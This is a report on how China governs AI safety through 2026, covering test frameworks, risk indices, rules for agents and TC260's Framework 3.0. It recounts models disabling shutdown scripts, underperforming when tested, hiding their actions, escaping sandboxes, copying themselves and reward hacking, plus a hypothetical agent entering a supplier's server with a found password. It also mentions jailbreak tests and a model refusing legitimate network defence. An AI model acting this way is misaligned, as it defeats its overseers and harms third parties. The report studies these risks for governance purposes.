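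Written red lines don't guarantee much either. AI Safety in China counted three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments by early 2025. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them, though it calls compliance patchy worldwide. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists four Western developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as having since weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a red line.

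### An association without a laboratory

In February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris, eight Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They called it China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up. The members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, three research laboratories (including Shanghai AI Laboratory), and two think tanks under the industry ministry (including CAICT).

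The British and American institutes test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biology. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found few signs that CnAISDA would do the same. CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. Its listed address and telephone number are Tsinghua's. Its leaders say the government supports it. Singer and colleagues find this credible, but the exact relationship is unclear.

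The association has nevertheless given people who worry about catastrophic risk a better platform. In July 2025 it hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary session on AI safety. One speaker, who runs a large think tank with ties to the state, warned there about CBRN misuse, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Singer and colleagues expect the association to matter mainly through the added influence of its members, several of which already test models.

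*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an Asia Society collection of observations from the following year's conference, describes that wider network more favourably. Triolo argues that foreigners who kept looking for a single Chinese safety institute were asking the wrong question, since China spreads the work over many bodies. He considers Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable of them. It trains its own large models and runs OpenCompass, a platform that covers hundreds of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models).

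Skill in testing models is of limited use without access to them. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand to see a model from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek before release, or that a bad test result would affect the regulator's approval. The laboratory also develops models, so a competitor might reasonably object to handing over an unreleased one.

### Red lines, yellow lines and what follows

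Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. The framework links test results to decisions, which the December commitments did not do.

The framework divides risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks to society. For its own tests, the laboratory chose seven areas:

- cyber offence;
- biological and chemical risks;
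- persuasion and manipulation;
- strategic deception and scheming, in which a model hides what it is trying to do;
- uncontrolled AI research, in which a system develops AI without supervision;
- self-replication;
- collusion between AI systems.

In each area, assessors consider the environment a model would run in, where the threat would come from, and which capability would make the harm possible. From this they derive red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are early warnings tied to concrete scenarios that could lead to those outcomes. A model's position relative to these lines determines what its developer should do.

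| Zone | Position of the model | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Routine deployment and continued monitoring |
| Yellow | Past the yellow line but short of the red | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both |

A company that applied this to the unreleased model in the second test case could not ignore the model just because the public doesn't use it. If the model's working attacks put it in the yellow zone, the company would have to restrict which engineers could use it and protect it better. If they put it in the red zone, the company might have to stop training the model. The Interim Measures do not require companies to do any of this.

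The framework is voluntary, however, and developers that adopt it judge their own results. A company with a popular product and a borderline score has an incentive to find that the model is still in the yellow zone.

In its first round of tests, in 2025, the laboratory placed no model in the red zone. Most models were past the yellow line for persuasion, and for most models the testers could not rule out that they were also past it in biology and chemistry. Most models were in the green zone for self-replication, but over half the models had shown a tendency to copy themselves in other tests by the laboratory that gave them a reason to do so. A model's zone therefore depends a good deal on the scenario the testers choose. A later round included agents interacting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and the laboratory tentatively concluded that these interactions might not make the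 agents less safe.

### Concordia's risk index

Concordia also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which publishes regular comparisons of models. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 leading developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The platform covers four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

For each domain, Concordia gives a model a capability score, based on benchmarks of what it knows or can do, and a safety score, based on benchmarks of how well it refuses harmful requests, resists tricks or tells the truth. A risk index combines the two scores, so a model with strong abilities and weak safeguards scores worst. The table shows some results from *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, Concordia's summary of the first report.

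| Benchmark | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval2 (vulnerability exploitation) | Exploiting software flaws | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Hacking exercises | Top score rose from 25 to 40 |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding faults in laboratory protocols | Four models beat human experts |
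| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology questions | 15% of models refused over 80%; 35% refused under 20% |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful chemistry questions | 30% of models refused over 80%; 25% refused under 40% |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 ways of getting round refusals | 40% of models scored above 80; 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80; 30% scored below 50 |

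The biology results are directly relevant to the chatbot user with the failing cultures, who needs help finding the fault in a protocol. By late 2025, several models did this better than experts. A third of the models refused fewer than one in five questions that the testers considered harmful. His question sounds harmless, so models would presumably refuse it even less often.

Risk trends differed among Chinese developers. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models rose early in the year and then fell in cyber offence, biology and chemistry, while Tencent's Hunyuan models became much riskier in biology. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four domains, and only they consistently scored above 80 for resisting attempts to get round their refusals. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were far more capable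 than other models but no safer.

Concordia also reported that the highest risk index reached so far had risen over the year by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. This record can't fall, and one developer's careless release can raise it even if every other developer improves, so the record in biology could rise while indices at DeepSeek and Alibaba fell.

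In May 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter of that year, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One plausible explanation is that developers know how to train a model to refuse and have reasons to do it. China's compulsory content tests reward refusals, and a chatbot that explains nerve agents would bring bad publicity in any country. By contrast, no Chinese regulator was scoring models on whether they deceive their operators.

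In its next update, in August 2026, Concordia reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Nine months earlier, it had reported rises of 17% to 50% in a year. But Concordia had also launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July. The new version may have harder tests or different scoring, so the jump shows a growing danger only if Concordia ran the older models through it too. Models had certainly become more capable in the meantime, so some of the rise is probably real, but it is hard to judge how much from the headline figure.

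### What the number can and can't tell a regulator

The index is useful for comparison because Concordia gives every model the same questions and repeats the tests each quarter, whereas developers test their own models in different ways and choose which results to publish. If one company's models refuse 85% of harmful chemistry questions and another's refuse 30%, the second company can't claim that a higher refusal rate is technically out of reach. The comparison is also independent of the developers, but Concordia is not a detached observer of Chinese AI safety. It helped write the laboratory's framework and advocates more attention to these risks.

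Combining capability and safety into one number causes problems with open-weight models. A simplified index, which is not Concordia's own formula, could multiply a model's capability score by the percentage by which the model falls short of perfect safety.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Index as released | Index without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 | 8 | 80 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 16 | 40 |

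Model A looks half as risky as model B while both run on their developers' servers, but it is twice as risky if both companies publish the weights and someone removes the models' refusals. The combined index is therefore the sensible measure for a chatbot that its developer controls, but a regulator should look mainly at the capability score for downloadable weights. This distinction matters in practice because Concordia found that open-weight and proprietary models were broadly similar in both capability and safety, except in biology.

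A 50% rise in the index also doesn't mean that a catastrophe has become 50% more likely. The index has no natural unit, and actual harm depends on things that the questions don't test, such as access to a laboratory and materials, and a person with bad intentions. Answering multiple-choice questions about chemical weapons is particularly far removed from making them. A low score isn't firm evidence of safety either, since a better prompt or additional tools might bring out an ability that the benchmark missed.

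Loss of control is the hardest domain to measure. Concordia uses honesty as an early warning, because a dishonest model might misreport its abilities or intentions. This is reasonable but limited, since the agent in the third test case would do well on honesty if it truthfully reported that it had logged in to the supplier's server and switched off the monitoring.

Scenario tests come closer to such behaviour. In March 2025 a group that included Tsinghua researchers ran 14,400 simulations in which 12 leading language models made decisions in situations such as a war or a pandemic. AI Safety in China reports that many models chose harmful actions without malicious instructions and then tried to cover them up, and that models with stronger reasoning often behaved worse. The crises were fictional, and a model may behave differently when its actions affect a real server.

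### Coding models and cyberattacks

CAICT published the most detailed official test results on Chinese models in November 2025, alongside the report that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai for ordinary faults, such as incorrect code, and for misuse. AI Safety in China summarises the test design and figures.

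Testers asked models to write code from a description, rewrite existing code, and explain code in words. Writing code from a description produced the worst results. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used more advanced prompting tricks, the models refused less than 40% of the time. Models resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes. CAICT considered the potential for misuse lower when models explained code.

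Overall, CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable".

The compulsory content standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions in its refusal bank. The two figures come from different tests and aren't strictly comparable, and a downloadable coding model may never have gone through a filing. Still, the gap suggests that developers train refusals for the subjects on which officials test them, and malware is not among the standard's 31 risks.

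A model that can write working attack code may still fail to carry out an attack. Researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions built a more realistic test, PACEbench, in which a model must work through several machines and get past real defences. Seven frontier models managed some simple tasks, but none got past defences such as a web application firewall, which blocks suspicious traffic to a website. The researchers concluded in 2025 that models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks. That conclusion is probably out of date, given how fast Concordia's cyber scores were rising.

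CAICT's work shows that a body under a Chinese ministry can design such tests and publish unflattering results about three of the country's best-known developers. But the ratings had no legal effect on the two high-risk models.

### How much developers disclose

Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer runs tests like these itself. Concordia looked at 13 leading Chinese developers in 2025. Nine had published technical reports, but only three had given specific safety results, and none of those results concerned CBRN misuse or loss of control, according to ZDNet Korea.

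The research firm SemiAnalysis later examined 857 individual models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine had results available by the time of launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

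The percentage probably makes matters look somewhat worse than they are. A company that tests its main model thoroughly and releases five smaller versions without separate results would score one in six. Many of the 857 releases are also old, and few people would expect a bioweapons test of a weak model from 2021. SemiAnalysis counted only published results, so some developers may have tested their models without publishing the results. It also gave no comparable count for American companies.

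The Future of Life Institute's index, in which DeepSeek received a failing grade, also depends on what companies disclose. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies largely on public documents, supplemented by a survey that DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't answer. A company that does careful work in private would score badly under this method, though it would be hard to credit work that nobody else can see.

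Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* found that Chinese laboratories' technical papers occasionally describe agents exploiting network access that their test environment left open, and sometimes crashing internal systems. None of the laboratories reports an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or damaging another organisation's systems. Such incidents may not have happened, but they may also have gone undisclosed, since Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

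### Restraint at Z.ai and Moonshot

In 2026, two Chinese developers limited who could access powerful models or how they could be used. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August with improved coding and agent abilities, according to The New Indian Express' *As the world debates the risks of AI*. Concordia AI describes the launch as a staged release.

In a staged release, a developer makes a model available in steps, for example to selected users first, or on its own servers before it publishes the weights. This gives the developer time to find problems while it can still change or withdraw the model. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the delay also gives other companies time to fix their software. The developer can't recall the weights once they are public, so the value of the earlier stages depends on how it uses that time.

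Z.ai also kept a public list of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, which it said included only those already public. It later removed the list and announced that future findings would appear in state vulnerability databases. Colville sees this as a sign that the government controls what laboratories can disclose. Reporting flaws through an official channel has a good case behind it, since a careless list would help attackers, but removing the list also took away one of the few ways outsiders could see how capable the model was.

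The other developer, Moonshot, released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model in July 2026. Lawfare cites a joint American and British evaluation that found it roughly equal to American frontier models from about six months earlier. By the end of October, Concordia AI had reported that Kimi had curbed offensive cyber use.

Such limits work on Moonshot's own service, where the company can refuse requests and close accounts, but they barely work on downloaded copies of K3. The limits therefore most affect the service's customers, including some who want to defend a network and could be refused help. Loke recounts in the Asia Society collection that after OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, the defenders used Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 because an American model had refused to help.

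Both measures are voluntary restraint, since no published Chinese rule required them at the time, but they are a smaller sacrifice than withholding a model altogether. A staged release can even benefit a company commercially, because customers have to pay for access until the weights are free.

### Safety as a compliance obligation

After attending the 2026 World AI Conference, Graylin reported in the Asia Society collection that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, not as a research priority of their own. He says they follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He found comparatively little attention to weapons misuse. Loss of control was largely absent from the developers' priorities, though some safety institutions were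 paying more attention to it.

This is one visitor's account of conversations at a trade fair, and some of the people he spoke to had a stake in what they told him. Several argued that American limits on chip exports harm safety, because a laboratory short of computing power will test less thoroughly. That may be true, but companies that want more chips have a motive to say it. The claim about compliance is more credible because it doesn't particularly flatter the laboratories. It also fits the test results, in which models refuse best on the subjects that officials check.

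Triolo attended the same conference and saw a major change in Chinese thinking on safety. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Triolo's evidence comes mostly from research institutes and governance experts, while Graylin is describing companies that sell models.

The restraint at Z.ai and Moonshot came after Graylin's visit, so it might show that developers have started to change. The companies might equally have been anticipating new rules. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that the authorities were considering tighter controls on exports of advanced models and had discussed them with large technology companies. A developer that expected such controls would have good reason to show that it could manage a dangerous model responsibly, and outsiders couldn't distinguish that motive from real concern about the risks.

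Work on reward hacking is a better sign of independent interest. A model reward hacks when it finds an unintended way to score well on a task, for example by tampering with a test instead of fixing the program. In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team concluded that reward hacking was "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective", and DeepSeek has worked on reducing it in agents. The companies did this research without a regulator having to ask for it, and it is directly relevant to the agent that enters a supplier's server to finish its job. But commercial interest would be enough to explain the work, because an agent that cheats is also a poor product.

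Testing whether a model could help someone spread a pathogen has no comparable commercial benefit, and a bad result could delay a launch. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities across cyber, biology and loss of control. This finding came nearly two years after 17 companies promised rigorous testing and greater openness.

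## Agent rules and the third framework in 2026

In February 2026 the think tank CAICT added agents to its AI safety benchmark. Concordia AI reports that the agents in the first results, which ran on users' own devices, rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. China's compulsory tests check for harmful content but not for which tasks an agent will carry out.

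### From wrong answers to wrong actions

An agent can do harm that no content filter would detect. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a legal guide for companies, gives the example of a customer-service agent that should only look up orders but has permissions so broad that it issues refunds. In another, an administrator's agent stores a login, and an ordinary user later gets it to use that login to create an unauthorised account.

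The guide traces such failures to data, tools, permissions and outside systems as well as to the model, so testing the model alone is much less informative. The same model may be harmless when it can only read a calendar but dangerous when it can also run commands on a server, even though it would answer a bank of 2,000 questions identically in both cases. Responsibility is also harder to assign, because different companies may have trained the model, built the agent, written a plug-in and granted the permissions.

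Existing law still applies to the results of an agent's actions. According to the guide, a company whose agent leaks data or breaks into a system may face penalties under cybersecurity and data law, as well as claims for breach of contract or damages. A company without proper logs may also lose a dispute because it can't prove who authorised an action. These risks give companies good reason to be careful, but the penalties and claims mostly come after the damage.

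Agents became a practical problem for Chinese officials in early 2026, when the agent program OpenClaw spread quickly. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In March the national emergency response team, CNCERT, warned that instructions hidden in web pages could make OpenClaw leak data, and the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users. TC260 drafted a practice guide on installing, configuring and removing the program. Most of this advice was about outsiders hijacking an agent or exploiting its flaws, though CNCERT also warned that OpenClaw could misread what its user wanted.

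### The Implementation Opinions of May 2026

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents (the Opinions). Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains a full translation. The agencies define agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and execute autonomously. This definition fits the agent in the third test case far better than "generated content" does.

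Only ten of the 38 numbered points are about safety and governance. Nineteen describe uses the agencies want to encourage, from farming to courts. The three agencies are trying to restrain a technology they also have orders to spread, because the Opinions carry out a State Council plan for adoption of agents and new smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027. The target doesn't specify whether that is a share of users or of firms.

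Point 8 lists "loss of operational control" among the risks to guard against, beside data poisoning, privacy leaks, tampering with algorithms and system vulnerabilities. A CAC official used a similar phrase, *xíngwéi shīkòng* ("behavioural loss of control"), next to privacy leaks and unauthorised operations when answering journalists' questions. Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) gives the official answers in Chinese and English. Given the risks listed beside it, the phrase most naturally means an agent that misbehaves while doing its job. This is much milder than people losing the ability to stop a system, although a severe case could well start as a mild one.

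The best-known passage is about detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. For the agent that goes looking for a fault in a payment system, this might work as follows:

- a monitor detects that the agent has logged in to a machine that isn't on its list;
- the monitor intervenes by pausing the agent and asking an engineer;
- if the agent tries to continue, a firewall blocks its connection;
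- the engineer recovers by restoring the settings that the agent changed.

Recovery is the least dependable of these. An engineer can restore a setting from a backup, but a payment may be hard to get back, and a leaked file may be impossible to get back.

Points 7 and 10 support the same approach. Point 7 proposes built-in rules and "guardrails" on behaviour, and suggests blockchain as one possible way to keep a record that nobody can alter undetected. Point 10 proposes that people and machines review an agent's actions together and intercept harmful ones. It also covers deliberate misuse, including automated attacks.

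### Levels of decision authority

Under point 6, the agencies want clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those it may make alone. The user should always have the right to know what the agent decides and to have the final say over it. An agent shouldn't go beyond what the user authorised.

The point doesn't assign any decision to a level. A firm might let its repair agent read error logs on its own and restart a server with permission, but never pay a supplier. Another might reasonably let the agent restart servers at night without permission.

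The value of the final say depends on how often the agent has to ask for approval. If a repair takes 300 steps and an engineer spends 20 seconds approving each one, the approvals take 100 minutes, and by the end the engineer is probably clicking "yes" without reading. Requiring approval for only five risky steps cuts this to less than two minutes, but then something has to recognise which steps are risky. An agent that treats a login found in an old file as just another way to reach a server won't ask before using it.

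Giving the user the final say also doesn't protect third parties if the user approves an unauthorised step. In the test case, the agent enters a supplier's server, which the firm that owns the agent has no right to authorise. If a careless engineer approved the step, the user would have had the final say, but the supplier would be no better off. The point does subject all three levels to law and ethics, and under point 7, guardrails should keep agents lawful, so the agencies have considered outsiders but have given them no part in the decision.

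Point 11 sorts agents by where people use them and what effects they could have. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the relevant regulators are to decide which uses to permit, and can impose filing requirements, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the agencies prefer self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

This makes sense for many products, since an agent that approves loans deserves more scrutiny than one that books meeting rooms. But it could put an agent with sweeping access to a company's network in the lighter tier because its tasks look like office work. The repair agent might be in either tier, depending on whether officials treat a shop's payment system as finance or as routine IT.

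### Whether the Opinions bind anyone

Press reports give the impression that developers have new duties. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes guidelines that "require developers" to improve their ability to detect and block misbehaviour. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* calls the guidelines rules.

The wording of the passage on detecting and blocking is weaker than that. The passage is in point 2, on improving the tools for building agents, in the part of the Opinions about strengthening the foundations for development. The Chinese sentence, which Sinocism prints beside an English translation, has no subject. The Opinions propose developing tools such as detectors of abnormal behaviour to improve the ability to discover, intervene, block and recover. This reads more like an item in a research programme,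 though a developer could read it as an instruction. The translations add to the confusion, because in the opening principles Geopolitechs often supplies "shall" where Sinocism has "we will" and the Chinese has neither.

When the Opinions name someone who must act, it is usually the authorities. They are to decide which uses are permitted in sensitive sectors, and the three issuing agencies are to coordinate the work, refine supporting policies and monitor progress. The text has no penalties or effective date. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) announced "implementation guidelines", and the legal guide for companies calls the Opinions a policy document that shows where regulation is heading.

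At least one secondary account describes the Opinions as enforceable from 15 July 2026. That is probably a mix-up with China's separate rules on AI services that imitate human interaction, which took effect that day but don't turn the Opinions into law.

The Opinions are a policy document with less authority than even a departmental rule, so they don't by themselves oblige any developer to install a monitor or limit an agent's permissions. They do commit three powerful agencies to a direction, and a company that ignores them may have trouble when it next needs something from one of those agencies. A regulator in a sensitive sector could also make the testing or recalls in point 11 compulsory if it has the legal power.

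### Standards in preparation

TC260 controls much of what might become compulsory. On 20 March 2026 the committee announced a working group for AI safety, known as WG9, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. At its first meeting he called for anticipating frontier risks. His laboratory co-wrote the voluntary framework of red and yellow lines, so he is familiar with how test results can trigger decisions.

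TC260's priorities for the year, published on 4 April, were closer to everyday products. They covered the grading of AI applications, the maturity of companies' safety capabilities, human-like services, agent safety, guardrails and data protection. Concordia AI also reported that a national standard on agent security frameworks was already being drafted, along with an industry standard on the security of the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools.

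A more important project became public in September. Outlook India reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, and quotes Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, as saying it would be the first of its kind in the world. A standard for agents in general would go further than the Opinions, which supported mandatory standards only for particular fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public security.

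The September report gives neither the standard's contents nor a date, so nothing in the standard was compulsory then. Some rules will be much easier to draft than others, because an inspector can check whether an agent has its own account, keeps a log and needs a person's approval for a payment. A rule that "the agent must not resist being switched off" would need a test in which a capable agent has some reason to resist, and the drafters would have to decide how many failures in a thousand attempts to accept.

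Drafters can also drop a hard-to-test subject from the final text, as TC260 did in 2024 with its sentence on self-replication and weapons.

In the Opinions, the agencies also promote standards for an Agent Interconnection Protocol and suggest a registration platform that would give agents digital identities and record what they can do. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, mentions a Chinese standard on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026. The prefix GB/Z marks a guidance document, which companies don't have to follow.

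Agent identities would help the supplier in the test case if its server accepted only registered agents with permission to enter. They wouldn't help much against an agent that logs in with a human employee's password, as this one does, because the login would look like the employee's.

| Text | Stage by September 2026 | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| TC260 practice guide on OpenClaw | Draft | No |
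| Implementation Opinions | Issued 8 May | No; they direct the authorities |
| GB/Z 185-2026 on agent identity | Issued | No |
| National standard on agent security frameworks | In drafting by spring | Not yet; its final status would decide |
| Mandatory standard on agent safety | Drafting begun | Only once it takes effect |
| Framework 3.0 | Issued 14 September | No |

### Statements from the top

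Chinese leaders talked more openly about control over AI in the summer of 2026 than before. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control" and asked the authorities to pay close attention to its intrinsic and derivative risks, according to The Straits Times.

On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, was much more specific. Outlook India reports that he urged particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes (closed test environments), get round safety boundaries and attack production systems outside. Such incidents had already occurred. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and in August Moonshot's Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, had got out of a test sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute.

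Neither statement places an obligation on companies. They are better evidence of what officials will ask their staff to work on, and Wang's is the stronger evidence because his agency guides TC260's work. AI Safety in China reported that CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority in 2025. Wang's remarks don't necessarily contradict that ranking, because CAICT was assessing a distant scenario and Wang was talking about test environments that leak today.

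Beijing was evidently willing to plan for models that escape human control, but other statements the same month indicate that it was unwilling to slow their development. On 13 September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes a China Daily editorial that dismissed calls by American executives to moderate frontier development as a "coordinated play" to keep American dominance. The foreign ministry, quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), wanted both more development and stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control".

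Tse says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. Geopolitechs describes a sharper disagreement over agents. It reports that many Chinese experts think the American scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions, when in practice people can impose computing quotas, spending limits, access controls and a shutdown switch.

An agent with a spending limit of 500 yuan can't easily finance its own escape. But a limit works only if the agent can't get round it, and in the sandbox incidents, capable systems got round limits that competent engineers had set. The repair agent also got past an access list after it found somebody else's password.

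### What changed in Framework 3.0

TC260 published Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the annual cybersecurity week. The official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names TC260 as the issuer, working under the CAC's guidance with the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology centre, and various research institutes and companies. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes the framework to "the Chinese government", which overstates its authority.

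Its legal status hasn't changed. In a state television interview, carried in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law agreed that companies don't have to follow it. He called it a yardstick regulators can use to assess a company. He also thought following it would earn a company its customers' trust, though this is probably truer of business customers, such as banks, than of individual users, such as teenagers.

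TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the second version's layout of five principles and three groups of risks. The preface attributes the revision mainly to AI's shift from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

In the preface, TC260 also raises a new concern about the pace of progress. It sees signs that models are beginning to optimise and improve themselves, with each improvement feeding the next, and asks whether people might become unable to foresee and control the speed and direction of development. The second version described a possible sudden leap in intelligence. Self-improvement could cause such a leap, and observers can look for it, for example by measuring how much of a laboratory's research its own models do. TC260 calls for "attention and vigilance" but sets no such measure in the preface.

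TC260 gives agents and robots their own categories among the application risks. Wen considers this a structural change, because what an agent does in cyberspace can now spill over into the physical world. The agent category has four entries:

- identity and permissions, such as stolen logins and excessive authorisation;
- reasoning and planning, such as misread intentions and hijacked goals;
- the use of tools, such as plug-ins that an attacker has poisoned;
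- memory, which may be false, contaminated or stolen.

The robot category covers faulty perception, physical accidents, unhealthy attachment to humanlike machines, and failures that spread through a group of robots. The last is closest to catastrophic risk. A warehouse robot that misjudges a shelf may injure a worker, but a fault in the software that coordinates thousands of vehicles could cause many accidents at once.

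### Models that deceive their testers

The passage most relevant to frontier models is in the section on inherent risks. TC260 warns that a model pursuing a task may break rules, obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass safeguards. It also warns that the model may deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

A box gives examples, which TC260 attributes to industry reports without naming the models. After a user told them to stop, some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Some detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed their actions, to get a more favourable result. Others broke out of isolation to raise their test scores and intruded into real systems outside.

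The earlier frameworks had mixed deception and resistance to shutdown with self-awareness. In the third framework, TC260 treats them as model faults that engineers can look for now. It still lists the more distant possibility of AI leaving human control altogether among the derivative risks. This separation makes it easier to write a requirement covering deception and resistance to shutdown without settling whether AI will ever leave human control.

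The examples also matter because a model that breaks out of a test environment does so before its public release, at a stage that Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts.

TC260 acknowledges in the box that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations, which in China rest largely on companies' own question banks.

Testing may not have caught up. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from state television, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. He didn't mention deceptive models. If the authorities can't yet test guardrails routinely, tests for a model that hides its abilities are probably further off. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described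 a fuller system, in which outside bodies verify a company's self-assessment and regulators carry out spot checks. That would be a real improvement on self-assessment alone if the outside bodies got access to models before release.

### Grades and the life of an agent

The third version keeps the five risk levels and the three factors that determine them from the second version, which introduced grading, as SESEC noted. CNR reports that the new version puts more emphasis on matching safeguards to the grade. In principle, this fixes an omission, because grading is useful only if it changes what companies do.

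According to OhmyNews, the framework leads to national standards, the standards lead to rules for each industry, and those rules shape companies' daily practice. This sequence is plausible, but a grade becomes compulsory only when a regulator writes it into a binding text.

The longest of the three appendices is a framework for managing the risks of agents. It runs to nine pages in the Chinese text, compared with three for the grading principles. According to OhmyNews, the framework covers an agent's whole life cycle. A company should give each agent a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve high-risk operations, and, when the agent is retired, withdraw its credentials and clear up any processes still running. The commentary compares this to managing an employee from hiring to the last day at work.

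Much of this is standard computer security practice, which is a strength because companies already know how to give an employee a limited account and close it when she leaves. Clearing up leftover processes is also one of the few measures that directly address an agent that keeps itself running, although the company has to know where all the processes are.

The comparison with employees fails in one respect, because an employee with limited permissions usually knows she shouldn't borrow a colleague's password and has a career to lose if she does. An agent's limits have to be built into the system itself, so old passwords must not be left in files where the agent can find them.

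OhmyNews calls the first framework a map, the second a legend and the third a practical manual. Each version is more practical than the one before because its advice is clearer, but following that advice has so far been voluntary.

### Cyberattack, weapons and open models

Framework 3.0 gives cyberattacks their own category. TC260 warns that attackers can now direct complex attacks in plain language and may build autonomous cyber weapons, while defences based on fixed rules and known samples fall behind. It also warns that an agent with a legitimate task may cross a boundary, form the intention to attack by itself and carry out the attack, which in a severe case could cause a large security incident without warning. A second box refers to research and tests in which advanced models completed multi-step attack simulations and broke out of test environments.

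Much less appears to have changed on CBRN misuse since Framework 2.0, which contained the passage on weapons knowledge that Sheehan and Singer singled out. Neither Xinhua's notice nor CNR's summary of 3.0 mentions biological or chemical weapons. OhmyNews says that the new framework includes all the catastrophic risks that Americans discuss, along with many they don't, such as threats to ideological security and the loss of cultural diversity. But it reports no new safeguard against weapons misuse, and weapons weren't among TC260's six priorities for standards in 2026 either.

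According to Concordia AI, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University argued in a lecture published in March 2026 that the threat of CBRN misuse had risen from low to medium. But officials in 2026 focused mostly on agents and cyberattacks, where there had been recent incidents.

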